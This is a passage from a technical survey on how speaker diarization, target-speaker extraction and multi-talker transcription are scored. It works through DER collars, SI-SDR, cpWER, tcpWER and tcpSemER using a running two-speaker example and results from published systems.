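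*SDBench* (Durmus, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) compared six systems on 13 datasets without a collar. Most of the researchers work at Argmax, which built one of the six systems. The datasets range from phone calls between two people to a radio programme with a median of 19 speakers per episode. PyannoteAI had the lowest DER here too, so its lead does not depend on the collar. The comparison is incomplete because Deepgram's service timed out on two datasets and usage limits meant Picovoice was tested on only two.

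In the same study, Durmus and colleagues separated errors in detecting speech from errors in recognising speakers by giving pyannote either perfect speech segments or perfect speaker identities and measuring how much error remained. The main source of error differed between datasets. A system that needs better speech detection for meetings may need better speaker recognition for a long radio programme, and a single DER averaged over both would hide this difference.

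NVIDIA says its Nemotron 3 Diarization model, from September 2026, ranked first of 12 systems on Voice Arena's Diarization-Bench at 14.72%. This is higher than pyannoteAI's 11.2% average in the table, but the two figures are comparable only if both tests used the same recordings, collar and treatment of overlap.

### How much the rules change the number

Scoring the same output with and without a collar shows the collar's effect most clearly. Han and colleagues did this on CHiME-6, the dinner parties recorded in people's homes, none of which they had used for training. DiariZen had a DER of 42.0% without a collar and 35.4% with 0.25 s on each side, a difference of 6.6 points due entirely to the scoring rule. For comparison, the change in grouping by Pálka and colleagues improved DiariZen's average by 1.5 points.

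On VoxConverse, DiariZen's developers report error rates between 8.7% and 10.1% without a collar, depending on the grouping method. Lanzendörfer and colleagues got 5.2% with a collar. Some of this difference may come from the recordings used, since Lanzendörfer and colleagues also included the development recordings, which DiariZen's developers left out of their test. A reader who saw only the error rates might think that one system made nearly twice as many mistakes as the other.

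The discrepancy is larger on AMI. DiariZen's developers report a DER of about 14% to 17% without a collar, while Lanzendörfer and colleagues report 23.7% with one. A collar normally lowers DER, so something else must differ, perhaps the microphone, the reference annotation or how each group ran the software. Agreeing on a collar would not be enough to make the published numbers comparable.

DER also depends on how the scorer averages across recordings. Durmus and colleagues pool the errors over a whole dataset before dividing by the total speaking time, whereas Lanzendörfer and colleagues average over recordings in their comparison by number of speakers. If one recording has 10 minutes of speech and a DER of 10%, and another has one minute of speech and a DER of 50%, pooling gives 13.6% and averaging over recordings gives 30%.

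Annotation conventions also differ on what counts as speech. DIHARD's annotators joined speech separated by pauses of 200 milliseconds or less and counted laughs, coughs and breaths as speaker activity. VoxConverse's reference marks short pauses as speech. Pálka and colleagues adapted to this by filling gaps of up to half a second in their system's output, which lowered DER by about half a point without changing how well the system told voices apart.

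Whatever the conventions, the human reference limits how low DER can go, because two careful annotators will not place every boundary at the same instant. If their boundaries differ by an average of d seconds and an average stretch of speech lasts L seconds, scoring one annotator against the other gives a DER of about 2d/L. In the 11-minute meeting that McKnight and colleagues studied, stretches lasted roughly two seconds, so a difference of 0.1 s would give a DER of 10%, and a difference of 0.01 s would give 1%.

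DIHARD aimed for boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the true ones. According to the evaluation plan by Ryant and colleagues, annotators typically needed more than 15 times the length of the recording, sometimes more than 30 times, and many could not do the work even after extensive training. For the phone calls and clinical interviews in the third challenge, the organisers replaced manual marking with forced alignment. Where annotators had less time, a DER in the low teens without a collar may partly reflect errors in the reference.

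Some developers have responded by moving away from timing-based diarization scores. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a December 2026 technical post about the French company's newest speech recognisers, points to shortcomings in those scores and favours ones calculated from the transcript. With transcript-based scores, a boundary that is 0.1 s off is not penalised as long as each word is assigned to the right person.

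## Transcribing one chosen speaker, 2018 to 2025

Diarization tracks every speaker in a recording, but often only one person matters. A phone, for example, has to transcribe its owner's request and ignore the conversation at the next table. *VoiceFilter* (Wang, Muckenhirn and colleagues, 2018) describes three drawbacks of separating a recording into individual voices and then choosing the owner's. The software has to work out how many people are talking, its training runs into the permutation problem, and it still has to identify which output is the owner's. A system that starts from a sample of the owner's voice avoids these problems because it has a single output with only one correct answer.

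### From an enrolment recording to clean audio

VoiceFilter, which came from Google, turns a mixed recording into a transcript of one person in five steps:

1. The target speaker provides an enrolment recording.
2. A neural network converts the enrolment recording into a speaker embedding of 256 numbers. It computes one for each overlapping window of 1.6 seconds and averages them.
3. A second network receives the embedding and a spectrogram of the mixture, which is a grid showing how strong the sound is at each frequency and moment. It produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every cell of the grid.
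4. The software multiplies the grid by the mask and converts the result back into sound.
5. An ordinary speech recogniser transcribes that sound.

A mask value of 0.8 reduces a cell's strength from 10 to 8. A cell that mostly contains a neighbour's voice might get a mask value of 0.1 and nearly disappear. The mask can only turn down a whole cell, so it cannot separate two voices that are both strong in the same cell.

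To train the second network, the researchers took two recordings of one reader and one of another. They added the second reader's voice to one of the first reader's recordings to make a simulated mixture, and used the first reader's other recording for enrolment. Because they had made the mixture, they had the first reader's clean recording and could train the network to reproduce it.

On mixtures of two people reading audiobooks, VoiceFilter cut the recogniser's WER from 55.9% to 23.4%. When the target read alone, WER barely changed, from 10.9% to 11.1%. This result depended on the variety of voices in training. On another collection of read speech, a VoiceFilter trained on 99 speakers raised the WER for a target reading alone from 6.1% to 21.1%, while one trained on 2,338 speakers lowered it slightly to 5.9%.

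SpeakerBeam, from NTT and its collaborators, works in nearly the same way. *Speaker activity driven neural speech extraction* (2021) describes it in three equations:

e = (1/T) Σ f(a_t)

m_t = g(y_t, e)

x̂_t = m_t ⊙ y_t

Here a_t is the enrolment recording at time t, T is its number of time steps, and f is the network that describes the voice. Averaging f's output over time gives the embedding e. The second network, g, uses e and the mixture y_t to compute the mask m_t, and multiplying the mask and mixture cell by cell gives the extracted speech x̂_t. SpeakerBeam trains both networks together, while VoiceFilter trains the voice network separately, mainly on about 34 million voice queries from some 138,000 people.

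Both methods depend on the target sounding different from the other speakers. *Improving speaker discrimination of target speech extraction with time-domain SpeakerBeam* (2020) reports that the original SpeakerBeam sometimes failed on similar voices, such as two speakers of the same sex, and that a version working directly on the sound wave performed much better. Any such system would fail on Cherry's tape of one person speaking two messages, because both messages would match the enrolment recording equally well, though Cherry's listeners could still use the meaning to separate them.

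### Scoring the sound and the words

With a simulated mixture, researchers can compare the extracted audio with the clean recording. The usual score is the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR. Borsdorf, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Speaker Extraction in the Presence and Absence of Target Speakers*, give the standard formula, which treats the clean signal s and the extracted signal ŝ as long lists of numbers:

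α = (ŝ · s) / ‖s‖²

SI-SDR = 20 log₁₀ ( ‖αs‖ / ‖αs − ŝ‖ )

The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. The scorer scales the clean signal to fit the extracted one as closely as possible and counts the rest as error. Suppose a signal has just two samples, (2, 0) when clean and (4, 1) after extraction. Then α is 8/4 = 2, the matching part is (4, 0), and the leftover has a length of 1. The ratio of the two lengths is 4, which gives 12 dB. Extracted audio at half the volume, (2, 0.5), also gets 12 dB.

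SI-SDR tests whether a system isolates the chosen voice, but an average can hide complete failures. If a system extracts the wrong person, its output has almost nothing in common with the target signal s and scores far below zero. If it scores 18 dB on 95 mixtures and −30 dB on five where it extracts the wrong person, its average is 15.6 dB, the same as for a system that extracts the right person every time and scores 15.6 dB on every mixture. SI-SDR also requires a clean copy of the target's voice, which a recording of a real room does not provide.

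Transcripts are usually scored by word error rate (WER) against a reference containing only the target's words. If A says "we should sell the house" while B, the target, says "no we should not", the reference contains only "no we should not".

| System's transcript | Errors against B's four words | WER |
|---|---|---|
| "no we should not" | none | 0% |
| "we should sell the house" | 1 deletion, 1 substitution, 2 insertions | 100% |
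| nothing | 4 deletions | 100% |
| both sentences, one after the other | 5 insertions | 125% |

In the second row, the scorer matches "we should", counts "no" as deleted, "sell" as a substitute for "not", and "the house" as two inserted words. The system transcribed the wrong person without a mistake and got the same score as one that wrote nothing. WER alone therefore cannot distinguish transcribing the wrong person from transcribing nothing. The difference matters to B, because an empty transcript leaves a gap in the record, while the wrong person's words show B proposing to sell the house.

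Counting each type of error separately would help, because an empty transcript produces only deletions. It would not solve the problem, since people in one conversation use many of the same words. If A had said "yes we should now", a transcript of A would have a WER of only 50% against B's words, although A meant the opposite.

### Telling the recogniser whom to follow

VoiceFilter and SpeakerBeam clean the audio before recognition. Many newer systems skip this step and give the recogniser information about the target speaker directly. In *Grounding Spoken LLMs in Multi-Speaker Audio via Diarization Conditioning*, Polok, Cornell and colleagues (2026) group these newer systems by whether that information is a speaker embedding, the enrolment recording itself, or the output of a diarization system.

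Mei and colleagues also built systems of the first two kinds and tested them on their two-voice Mandarin mixtures. With an embedding e, the system adjusts the recogniser's internal representation of the mixture, U_t, at every moment t:

H_t = w(e) ⊙ U_t + b(e)

The system computes w(e) and b(e) from the embedding, so they raise or lower the same features throughout the recording. The embedding summarizes the voice and may leave out details that would help tell two similar speakers apart.

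The alternative keeps the whole enrolment recording as a sequence R and uses cross-attention (CA):

H = LN(U + CA(U, R, R))

For each moment of the mixture, cross-attention computes a relevance score for every moment of the enrolment recording, then averages R using those scores as weights. The system adds this average to U, and LN, a normalisation step, keeps the numbers in a stable range.

Keeping all the detail didn't produce better transcripts. The embedding system got 15.5% of characters wrong and the attention system 16.4%, or 16.0% with a compressed enrolment sequence. The recording device mattered more, since the embedding system's error rate for the same pairs of utterances was 17.0% on iPhone recordings and 21.7% on Android ones.

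A system that relies on embeddings must also learn to use them for voices that were not in its training data, which requires training on many speakers. Training on too few can seriously hurt performance, as VoiceFilter's results with 99 speakers show. Researchers can simulate mixtures with thousands of speakers, but recordings of real conversations usually include far fewer.

### DiCoW and its four probabilities

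*DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using information about when the target is talking instead of a description of the target's voice. DiCoW stands for Diarization-Conditioned Whisper, and it builds on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which was designed for one speaker at a time. The group, mostly at Brno University of Technology, runs Whisper once per speaker and gives it four probabilities for each moment, as in *Pandemonium*.

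DiCoW calculates these from d(s, t), the diarization system's estimate of the probability that speaker s is talking at time t. For a target k, they are:

- silence: p_S = the product of (1 − d(s, t)) over all speakers
- target alone: p_T = d(k, t) × the product of (1 − d(s, t)) over all the other speakers
- others alone: p_N = (1 − p_S) − d(k, t)
- overlap: p_O = d(k, t) − p_T

There are four of these numbers however many people are in the room, and they add up to 1. The table shows them for A and B at two moments, rounded to two decimals.

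| Moment | Target | Silence | Target alone | Others alone | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.9, A at 0.2 | B | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| B at 0.9, A at 0.2 | A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Both at 0.95 | B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Both at 0.95 | A | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Whisper's encoder, the part that turns sound into an internal representation, is a stack of layers. Before each layer l, DiCoW changes the representation z at time t according to the probabilities:

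ẑ = p_S (W_S z + b_S) + p_T (W_T z + b_T) + p_N (W_N z + b_N) + p_O (W_O z + b_O)

Each W is a matrix, each b is a list of numbers, and every layer has its own set. When training starts, W_T and W_O leave z unchanged, W_S and W_N reduce it to zero in the first layer, and every b is zero. If z were the single number 10, the first moment in the table would give 10 × (0.72 + 0.18) = 9 in the run for B and 10 × (0.02 + 0.18) = 2 in the run for A. The recogniser therefore begins with something close to a recording in which the other speakers' turns are silent.

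Multiplying the audio itself by p_T + p_O would have much the same effect at this point, and the two methods performed about equally in tests before training. But muting the audio creates unnatural silences and treats moments when only the target is speaking the same as moments of overlap. DiCoW can learn separate adjustments for each case, and it did much better after training.

The last two rows of the table show its weakness. When A and B talk at once, both runs receive the same audio and the same four probabilities, so nothing indicates whose words each should write, and both may transcribe the same person. Polok and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the runs for different speakers exchange information, which lowered the error by two to three percentage points on mixtures of two overlapping voices.

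A later version, *SE-DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2026), takes its enrolment sample from the recording being transcribed. It searches the whole recording for the fixed-length stretch with the highest total p_T, where the target is most clearly speaking alone. The recogniser then attends to that stretch while it transcribes the rest, combining diarization with attention to the target's voice.

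Given the true speaking times, the change cut the error from 16.0% to 9.7% on mixtures of three voices that all start together. This error is a stricter form of WER that also checks who spoke and roughly when. On real meetings, where people overlap much less, the change cut the error by about 0.2 points. The error was 9.9% even when two other people talked all the way through the stretch.

With automatic diarization, the error on the three-voice mixtures was 29.3%. The version of DiariZen that supplied the speaking times could mark at most two people at once, so it nearly always missed one of the three, and the recogniser could not follow the missed speaker.

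### An audio language model that writes out its reasoning

*Thinking in cocktail party*, from Xiaomi researchers, describes a system that also attends to the enrolment recording, but with an audio language model. An audio encoder processes the enrolment speech and the mixture as one joined recording, and a small language model with about half a billion parameters writes the transcript from the encoder's output. The system has no separate network for recognising speakers.

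The data came from LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobook readings. The full set combined these readings with 1,920 hours of two-voice mixtures and 2,880 hours of three-voice mixtures made from them, about 5,760 hours in total. Each speaker in a mixture took a turn as the target.

The researchers trained the model in three stages. In the first, it learned to produce only the transcript. In the second, it also learned to write reasoning before the transcript, from examples the researchers made by filling in a template. They had made the mixtures themselves, so they could look up the number of speakers, each one's sex, and when each one started and stopped.

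For the template, the researchers rated each voice's similarity to the enrolment recording from 1 to 5. They computed the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, multiplied it by five, rounded down and added one. A similarity of 0.33 becomes level 2, and 0.99 becomes level 5.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on 20,000 recordings that the model had got wrong. For each one, the model generated eight answers. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward had two parts:

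reward = (1 − WER) + 1 if the answer has the required format

In the house example, a correctly formatted answer would earn 2 points if it contained B's words and 1 point if it contained A's words or was empty. Like WER, the reward therefore does not favor silence over the wrong person's words.

| WER after each stage | Target alone | Two voices | Three voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 8.1% | 7.4% | 17.24% |
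| With written reasoning | 3.88% | 5.29% | 13.57% |
| With reinforcement learning | 3.65% | 4.84% | 12.23% |

After the first stage, the model did slightly worse when the target spoke alone than when somebody else was talking too, which a test made only of mixtures would not have revealed. The researchers noticed that it tended to drop words from single-speaker recordings, and suggest that it had learned to suppress competing voices and sometimes suppressed the target as well.

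It is less clear how much the reasoning itself helped. When the researchers retrained the second stage without the similarity levels, the two-voice WER rose from 5.29% to 6.08%, so the levels evidently matter. But 6.08% is well below the first stage's 7.4%, and part of that gain may come from more training. Leaving out the speakers' sex made almost no difference, and leaving out the start and stop times slightly improved the result.

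Reasoning helped Xiaomi's next model less. The model, described in *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (Fan, Su and colleagues, 2026), includes a language model of about eight billion parameters, and its training data includes roughly a million hours of speech. On two-voice mixtures its WER was 4.11% without reasoning and 3.87% with it, and on three-voice mixtures it was 12.29% either way. An ordinary recogniser that transcribes whatever it hears had a WER of 69% on the same two-voice mixtures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general-purpose model from Google, got 48% when given the enrolment recording and told to transcribe only that speaker.

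### When the target never speaks

In the 2025 study's training and tests, the target always spoke. For a recording with one voice, the reasoning template stated that the speaker "must be the target speaker". In conversation, a lone voice often belongs to someone else. A person who does a quarter of the talking in a meeting is silent for most of it, and a system that always transcribes somebody will transcribe other people during those silences. Recordings without the target are the most direct test of whether a system can ignore other voices, because the correct transcript is empty.

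The ordinary scores don't work on recordings in which the target speaker never speaks. WER would divide by zero because the reference has no words, and SI-SDR fails because every value in the clean signal is zero. The usual safeguard of adding a tiny constant to the SI-SDR formula gives every output the same score, whether it is silence or a stranger's voice. Borsdorf and colleagues moved the constant so that perfect silence scores 0 dB and any sound scores lower. With two other people talking, a standard model trained only with the target present scored −184.2 dB. It extracted one of the two voices, apparently at random, and the result was quite intelligible.

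They then trained the model on all four combinations of one or two speakers with the target present or absent.

| Training | Two voices, target present | Two voices, target absent | One voice, target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target always present | 16.9 dB | −184.2 dB | −176.0 dB |
| All combinations | 9.5 dB | −4.3 dB | −16.2 dB |
| All combinations, fewer absent targets | 14.7 dB | −17.5 dB | −11.2 dB |

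The model learned to output silence, but it sometimes did so while the target was talking, which accounts for much of the fall from 16.9 to 9.5 dB. Using only 15% of the recordings without a target kept most of the benefit with a smaller drop. If its failures scored about as badly as the original model's, an average of −17.5 dB would mean that it failed roughly one time in ten.

The other option is to extract a voice first and then check whether it belongs to the target. *Listen only to me!* (2022) compares this with training the system to output silence when the target isn't speaking. The check's reliability depends on the sample of the target's voice. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) covers voice assistants, where the only sample is the wake word, often spoken in a noisy room. There, a speaker check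 rejected many of the wrong people but also a substantial fraction of genuine users.

Researchers report two rates for transcripts. The rejection rate is the share of recordings without the target for which the system correctly writes nothing. The false rejection rate is the share of recordings with the target for which it wrongly writes nothing. Neither means much alone, because a system that never writes anything has a perfect rejection rate.

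Fan and colleagues used single-voice audiobook recordings to measure how often systems wrote nothing when the target speaker was absent (the rejection rate) and when the target was speaking (the false rejection rate). Ordinary recognisers had a rejection rate of 0%. The new Xiaomi model had a rejection rate of 79.6% and a false rejection rate of 0.4%. Its training included about 10,000 hours of recordings without the target, and its reasoning template now requires a similarity level of at least 3 before it identifies anyone as the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher rejection rate, 81.8%, but a false rejection rate of 21.3%.

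Which of the two makes fewer mistakes depends on how often the target speaks. If the target speaks in half of 100 such recordings, the Xiaomi model would make about 10 errors and Gemini about 20. If the target speaks in only 10 of them, as might happen with one person in a group of ten, each would make about 18. Nearly all of those errors would be transcriptions of a stranger's words, which would not show up in a test where the target speaks in every recording.

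In *SpeakerTurn*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the Xiaomi model further and got much lower error rates, but the same speech synthesiser produced both the training and test recordings. In the first test, the adapted model correctly wrote nothing for all 40 recordings without the target speaker. On a further 750 such recordings, it wrongly wrote something for nine (1.2%), and a version that wrote out its reasoning did so for 15. The perfect result on the first test is consistent with the second, because a model with a 1.2% error rate would make no errors on 40 recordings about 60% of the time.

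## Scoring who said what, 2019 to 2026

A system that transcribes one chosen speaker produces a single text to score. A transcript of a whole meeting contains several texts, each labeled with a speaker. DER measures only who spoke when, and WER only the words, so neither is enough to score the whole transcript.

In the house example, A says "we should sell the house" and B says "no we should not". Suppose a system transcribes both people but assigns "we should sell the house no" to speaker 1 and "we should not" to speaker 2. Read in order, all nine words are correct, so WER is 0%. DER can also be 0%. If A speaks from 0 to 2 s, B speaks from 2 to 3.3 s, and "no" takes 0.2 s, the system changes speaker 0.2 s late, which is within the usual quarter-second collar. Without a collar, DER is 0.2/3.3, or 6.1%.

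Despite these scores, the transcript attributes the objection to the wrong speaker. A seems to suggest the sale and then reject it, and B's "we should not" reads as agreement with A.

### Counting words under the wrong label

El Shafey, Soltau and Shafran (2019), in *Joint Speech Recognition and Speaker Diarization via Sequence Transduction*, proposed a score for this kind of mistake, the word diarization error rate. They worked at Google on a system that wrote down conversations between doctors and patients and marked each turn with the speaker's role. It produced words and labels together, without times, so DER didn't suit it. They took the idea from a task in NIST's autumn 2003 evaluation plan and defined the score as:

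word diarization error = (C_wrong + S_wrong) / (C + S)

C is the number of correctly recognised words and S is the number of substituted ones. C_wrong and S_wrong count the words in each group with the wrong speaker label. In the house example, all nine words are recognised correctly and one has the wrong label, so the error is 1/9, or 11.1%.

On 404 test conversations, the Google system had a word diarization error of 2.2%, compared with 15.8% for a conventional system that combined separate diarization and recognition. Its word error rate was slightly higher, at 19.3% against 18.7%. The conventional system told speakers apart only by voice, whereas the Google system could also use their words, since doctors ask most of the questions about symptoms. El Shafey and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from the words. A low error rate on such conversations is therefore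 weak evidence that a system can follow a voice.

The formula also leaves out deleted and inserted words, because they have no matching word whose speaker label can be compared. If the system omits B's sentence, its word diarization error is 0%. El Shafey and colleagues therefore said that the score must be read together with WER.

Kons, Dekel and colleagues at IBM (2026), in *Word Timestamps and Speaker Attribution with a Non-Autoregressive LLM*, found that the choice of error measure affects how systems rank. They tested several systems on business meetings recorded with one distant microphone. A pipeline that ran diarization first and then recognised each segment had a word diarization error of 13.8%, better than the 15.5% of an IBM model that did both at once. But the pipeline did worse on cpWER, which also counts missing words, at 46.7% against 41.7%. Kons and colleagues think the pipeline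 probably skipped whole segments of speech.

They report another, less convincing reversal. Their new model adds speaker labels to an existing transcript. Given the correct transcript, it had a higher average word diarization error than Microsoft's VibeVoice but a much lower cpWER. With a transcript from a recogniser, its average cpWER was 24.6%, slightly worse than VibeVoice's 23.3%.

Researchers still use word diarization error, particularly for audio language models. *Beyond Mimicry*, a November 2026 paper, prefers it to DER because these models write text in discrete steps, and rounding the times of speaker changes can distort a time-based score. The paper describes word diarization error as covering only correctly transcribed words, whereas Google's formula also includes substitutions, so figures from different papers may not be quite comparable.

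### Comparing each person's whole transcript

cpWER stands for concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate. Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues (2020), in *CHiME-6 Challenge*, introduced it for a competition on the home dinner parties, where for the first time in the CHiME series systems had to work out who was speaking as well as what they said. The scorer computes it in three steps:

1. Join all of each person's words into one text, in both the reference and the system's output.
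2. Calculate the WER for every way of pairing real speakers with system speakers.
3. Report the lowest.

As a formula, with N for the total number of reference words:

cpWER = min over pairings of [ Σ errors(speaker k's words, words under the paired label) ] / N

The house example has two possible pairings. If speaker 1 is A and speaker 2 is B, "no" is an insertion for A and a deletion for B, which makes two errors. The other pairing gives eight errors. cpWER uses the pairing with fewer errors, so it is 2/9, or 22.2%.

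If the system finds too few or too many speakers, the scorer adds empty transcripts until the numbers match. Every word from a missed speaker then counts as a deletion, and every word assigned to an invented speaker counts as an insertion.

| System's mistake | WER in order | Word diarization error | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts "no" under A's label | 0% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Puts B's whole sentence under A's label | 0% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
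| Leaves B's sentence out | 44.4% | 0% | 44.4% |

cpWER is the only one of the three that registers every mistake in the table. It also penalises giving B's sentence to A twice as much as leaving it out. As *TS-SEP* (2023) explains, the words count as deletions for one person and insertions for the other, even if the system recognised all of them correctly. That seems reasonable for a record of a meeting, where attributing a statement to the wrong person can do more harm than a gap. It also means that a system can improve its score by leaving out speech when it is unsure who said it.

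A word with the wrong speaker label doesn't always count as two errors, because the scorer combines an insertion and a deletion into one substitution where it can. Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* that the counts of insertions, deletions and substitutions are not a reliable way to tell mishearing from mislabelling.

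cpWER also counts words swapped between two people who are talking at once, which *Once more Diarization* (2024) gives as a reason to use it instead of DER. A good cpWER on a conversation with a lot of overlap is therefore evidence that a system can keep voices out of each other's transcripts.

Watanabe and colleagues also measured how much diarization errors affect the transcript. With the same audio processing and speech recogniser, their baseline had a transcription error rate of 61.2% on the test dinners when they supplied the true speaking times and 77.9% when it had to estimate them.

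Such comparisons require the true speaking times, so researchers have tried to estimate the share of speaker errors from the transcript alone. *SoulX-Transcriber* (2026) subtracts ordinary WER from cpWER, which gives 22.2 percentage points in the house example. But ordinary WER needs all the words in a single order, and there is no single correct order when people start speaking together. A system that writes B's sentence before A's could have a cpWER of 0% and a high WER, which would make the difference negative.

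Von Neumann and colleagues suggest estimating speaker error by relabelling each segment of the system's output with whichever speaker gives the fewest errors, recalculating the score, and subtracting the result from cpWER. The estimate depends on how the system divides its output. If "we should sell the house no" is a single segment, relabelling doesn't reduce the errors and the estimate is zero. If "no" is a separate segment, the scorer moves it to B and the estimate is 22.2 points. The relabelled score favours short segments, so von Neumann and colleagues advise against using it to rank systems.

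### Checking when each word was said

cpWER ignores time. Over an hour, one person says "the" and "and" many times, and the scorer may match a word from the fifth minute with one from the fiftieth if this lowers the error. Cornell and colleagues, who organised the next two CHiME challenges on distant speech, point out that cpWER also gave teams no reason to mark accurately when each utterance began and ended. Users need those times to find the recording and check a doubtful passage.

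For the 2023 challenge, the organisers still counted word errors but paired the speakers by DER. The 2025 paper by von Neumann and colleagues describes a new problem this caused. If two people talk at nearly the same times, the wrong pairing may have a slightly lower DER, and the scorer then compares each person's words with the other's.

The organisers changed to tcpWER, the time-constrained version of cpWER, for the 2024 challenge. von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2023), in *MeetEval*, had proposed it along with free scoring software. tcpWER pairs speakers and counts errors in the same way as cpWER, but a reference word and a system word can match only if they overlap in time or the gap between them is no longer than a collar c:

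gap = max(start_ref − end_sys, start_sys − end_ref)

A gap longer than c rules out both a correct match and a substitution, so the scorer counts a deletion and an insertion.

Suppose the system gives every word in the house example to the right person, but places B's "not" at 11 s instead of 3.0 to 3.3 s. cpWER is 0%. The gap is 7.7 s, so with the usual collar of 5 s the word counts as two errors and tcpWER is 2/9, or 22.2%. At 7 s, the gap would be 3.7 s and tcpWER would be 0%.

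Unlike the collar in DER, this one removes nothing from scoring, and a very large one makes the score the same as cpWER.

Systems often give times only for whole segments, so the scoring software estimates each word's timing from its length in letters. B's sentence has 13 letters and lasts 1.3 s, or 0.1 s per letter. "No" runs from 2.0 to 2.2 s, "we" to 2.4 s, "should" to 3.0 s and "not" to 3.3 s. For the system's output, the software uses only the midpoint of each word's interval. Otherwise, a system could make its words easier to match by stretching them over long silences.

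Von Neumann and colleagues chose a 5 s collar after testing different collars on one system's transcripts of re-recorded audiobook readings. The error rate fell quickly as the collar grew, then hardly changed between 3 and 10 s. Collars under 4 s rejected some correct matches because of inaccurate reference times and estimated word times. Later work has mostly kept the 5 s collar, including *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), *MS-Bench* (2026) and the public leaderboard EMMA JSALT25, which counts characters instead of words for Mandarin.

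The five-second collar used in tcpWER is longer than the average utterance in Cornell and colleagues' four test collections, which was about two to four seconds, so a word can end up in a different turn without penalty. In 2025, von Neumann and colleagues shifted timestamps at random and found that tcpWER did not change until the shifts exceeded the collar. tcpWER can thus detect a sentence placed in the wrong part of a meeting, but it gives little information about whether the system noticed exactly when one person interrupted another.

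The time check raises the error rate more on some recordings than on others. The baseline system of the 2023 challenge had a cpWER of 20.3% and a tcpWER of 20.4% on two-person interviews, but 56.8% and 61.7% on Amazon's dinners. The 2025 paper describes one transcript from those dinners with a cpWER of 38.2% and a tcpWER of 51.0%. The system had recognised the words and detected the periods of speech roughly correctly, but had put words into the wrong periods.

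Scoring the words also makes it easier to compare diarization systems trained on different kinds of annotation. NVIDIA researchers used tcpWER for this reason in *Nemotron 3 Diarization* (2026), keeping the same speech recogniser and changing the source of the speaking times. On business meetings recorded with one distant microphone, tcpWER was 17.8% with the true times and 34.1% with those from an earlier NVIDIA system, Sortformer v2.1. Nearly half of the error with Sortformer's times therefore came from mistakes about who was speaking when.

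### Separating overlapped from single-speaker speech

Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, split tcpWER to find out how much of the error comes from people talking at once. They sort the reference utterances into those that overlap with somebody else's speech and those that don't, then count the errors in each group:

tcpWER = (E_ov + E_1spk) / N

E_ov is the number of word errors in overlapped utterances, E_1spk is the number in the others, and N is the total number of reference words. E_ov / N and E_1spk / N show how much each group adds to the overall word error rate. E_ov / N_ov, where N_ov counts only the reference words in overlapped utterances, shows how hard those utterances were, and E_1spk / N_1spk does the same for the rest.

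Overlapped speech can contribute most of the errors even when its error rate is only slightly higher than that of other speech. DiCoW, the diarization-guided version of Whisper, had a tcpWER of 36.8% on Amazon's dinners. The error rate was 37.7% within overlapped utterances and 34.6% within the others. Overlapped utterances still contributed 26.9 of the 36.8 points, mainly because they contained 20,592 of the 28,830 words.

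That is 71% of the words, although people overlap for only about a quarter of the running time in those dinner recordings. The share of words is higher because, as in NIST's 2004 word scoring, one short "yeah" from a neighbour makes the speaker's whole sentence count as overlapped. The overlapped score therefore includes many words that nobody else was talking over, and systems are probably worse at picking out one voice from under another than that score suggests.

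### Deciding which differences count

Before comparing transcripts, scoring software applies text normalisation, rules that remove differences that shouldn't count as errors. The CHiME-6 scorer, for example, deleted tags such as "[laughs]" and changed "mhm" and "mm" to "hmm". If B says "um no we should not" and the system leaves out "um", WER is 1/5, or 20%, if the rules keep such sounds and 0% if they remove them.

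The rules for the 2023 CHiME challenge kept more of what people literally said than the 2024 rules, which removed all sounds that aren't words. When Tawara and colleagues rescored the four best systems from the 2024 challenge under the 2023 rules, tcpWER rose by between 17% and 56% of its original value, depending on the dataset. A system with a tcpWER of 20% would score between 23.4% and 31.2% for the same output.

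The scoring rules also affect what the score shows about attention. A listener's "mm-hmm" often overlaps someone else's sentence, so transcribing it is a good test of hearing a second voice. If the rules delete such sounds, a system probably loses nothing by missing them. Deleting them may be the right choice for someone who only wants a readable record.

### Weighting errors by meaning

Even after normalisation, WER counts some harmless differences as errors, such as writing "hi" for "hey" (*mu-bench*, 2026). More seriously, it penalises losing "not" no more than losing "the". Tawara and colleagues introduced the time-constrained minimum-permutation semantic error rate (tcpSemER) to give more weight to errors that change the meaning.

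The scorer first matches words and speakers as in tcpWER, and uses the matches to pair each reference utterance R with the system's version H. A small language model converts each into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning. The cosine similarity between the two lists determines the size of the error, where |R| and |H| are the numbers of words:

- error = (1 − similarity) × |R| if both utterances exist
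- error = |R| if the system missed the utterance
- error = |H| if the system invented it

tcpSemER is the sum of these errors divided by the number of reference words. Tawara and colleagues illustrate the difference with utterances from real systems:

| What the person said | What the system wrote | WER | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is lovely | it is not | 33% | 67% |
| yeah that is a mat | yeah that is a lot | 20% | 83% |
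| that is a great idea chris | that is a great idea chris yeah yeah yeah | 50% | 5% |
| or maybe like a slogan | that could be like a slogan | 60% | 12% |

In the first row, the similarity is 0.33, so the error is 0.67 × 3, or about two words out of three. The single wrong word counts twice as much as it does in WER. The three extra words in the third row add almost nothing to the error.

The same change of normalisation rules raised tcpSemER by only between 3% and 21%, compared with between 17% and 56% for tcpWER. tcpSemER still rose because it relies on tcpWER's word matching, which the rules affect.

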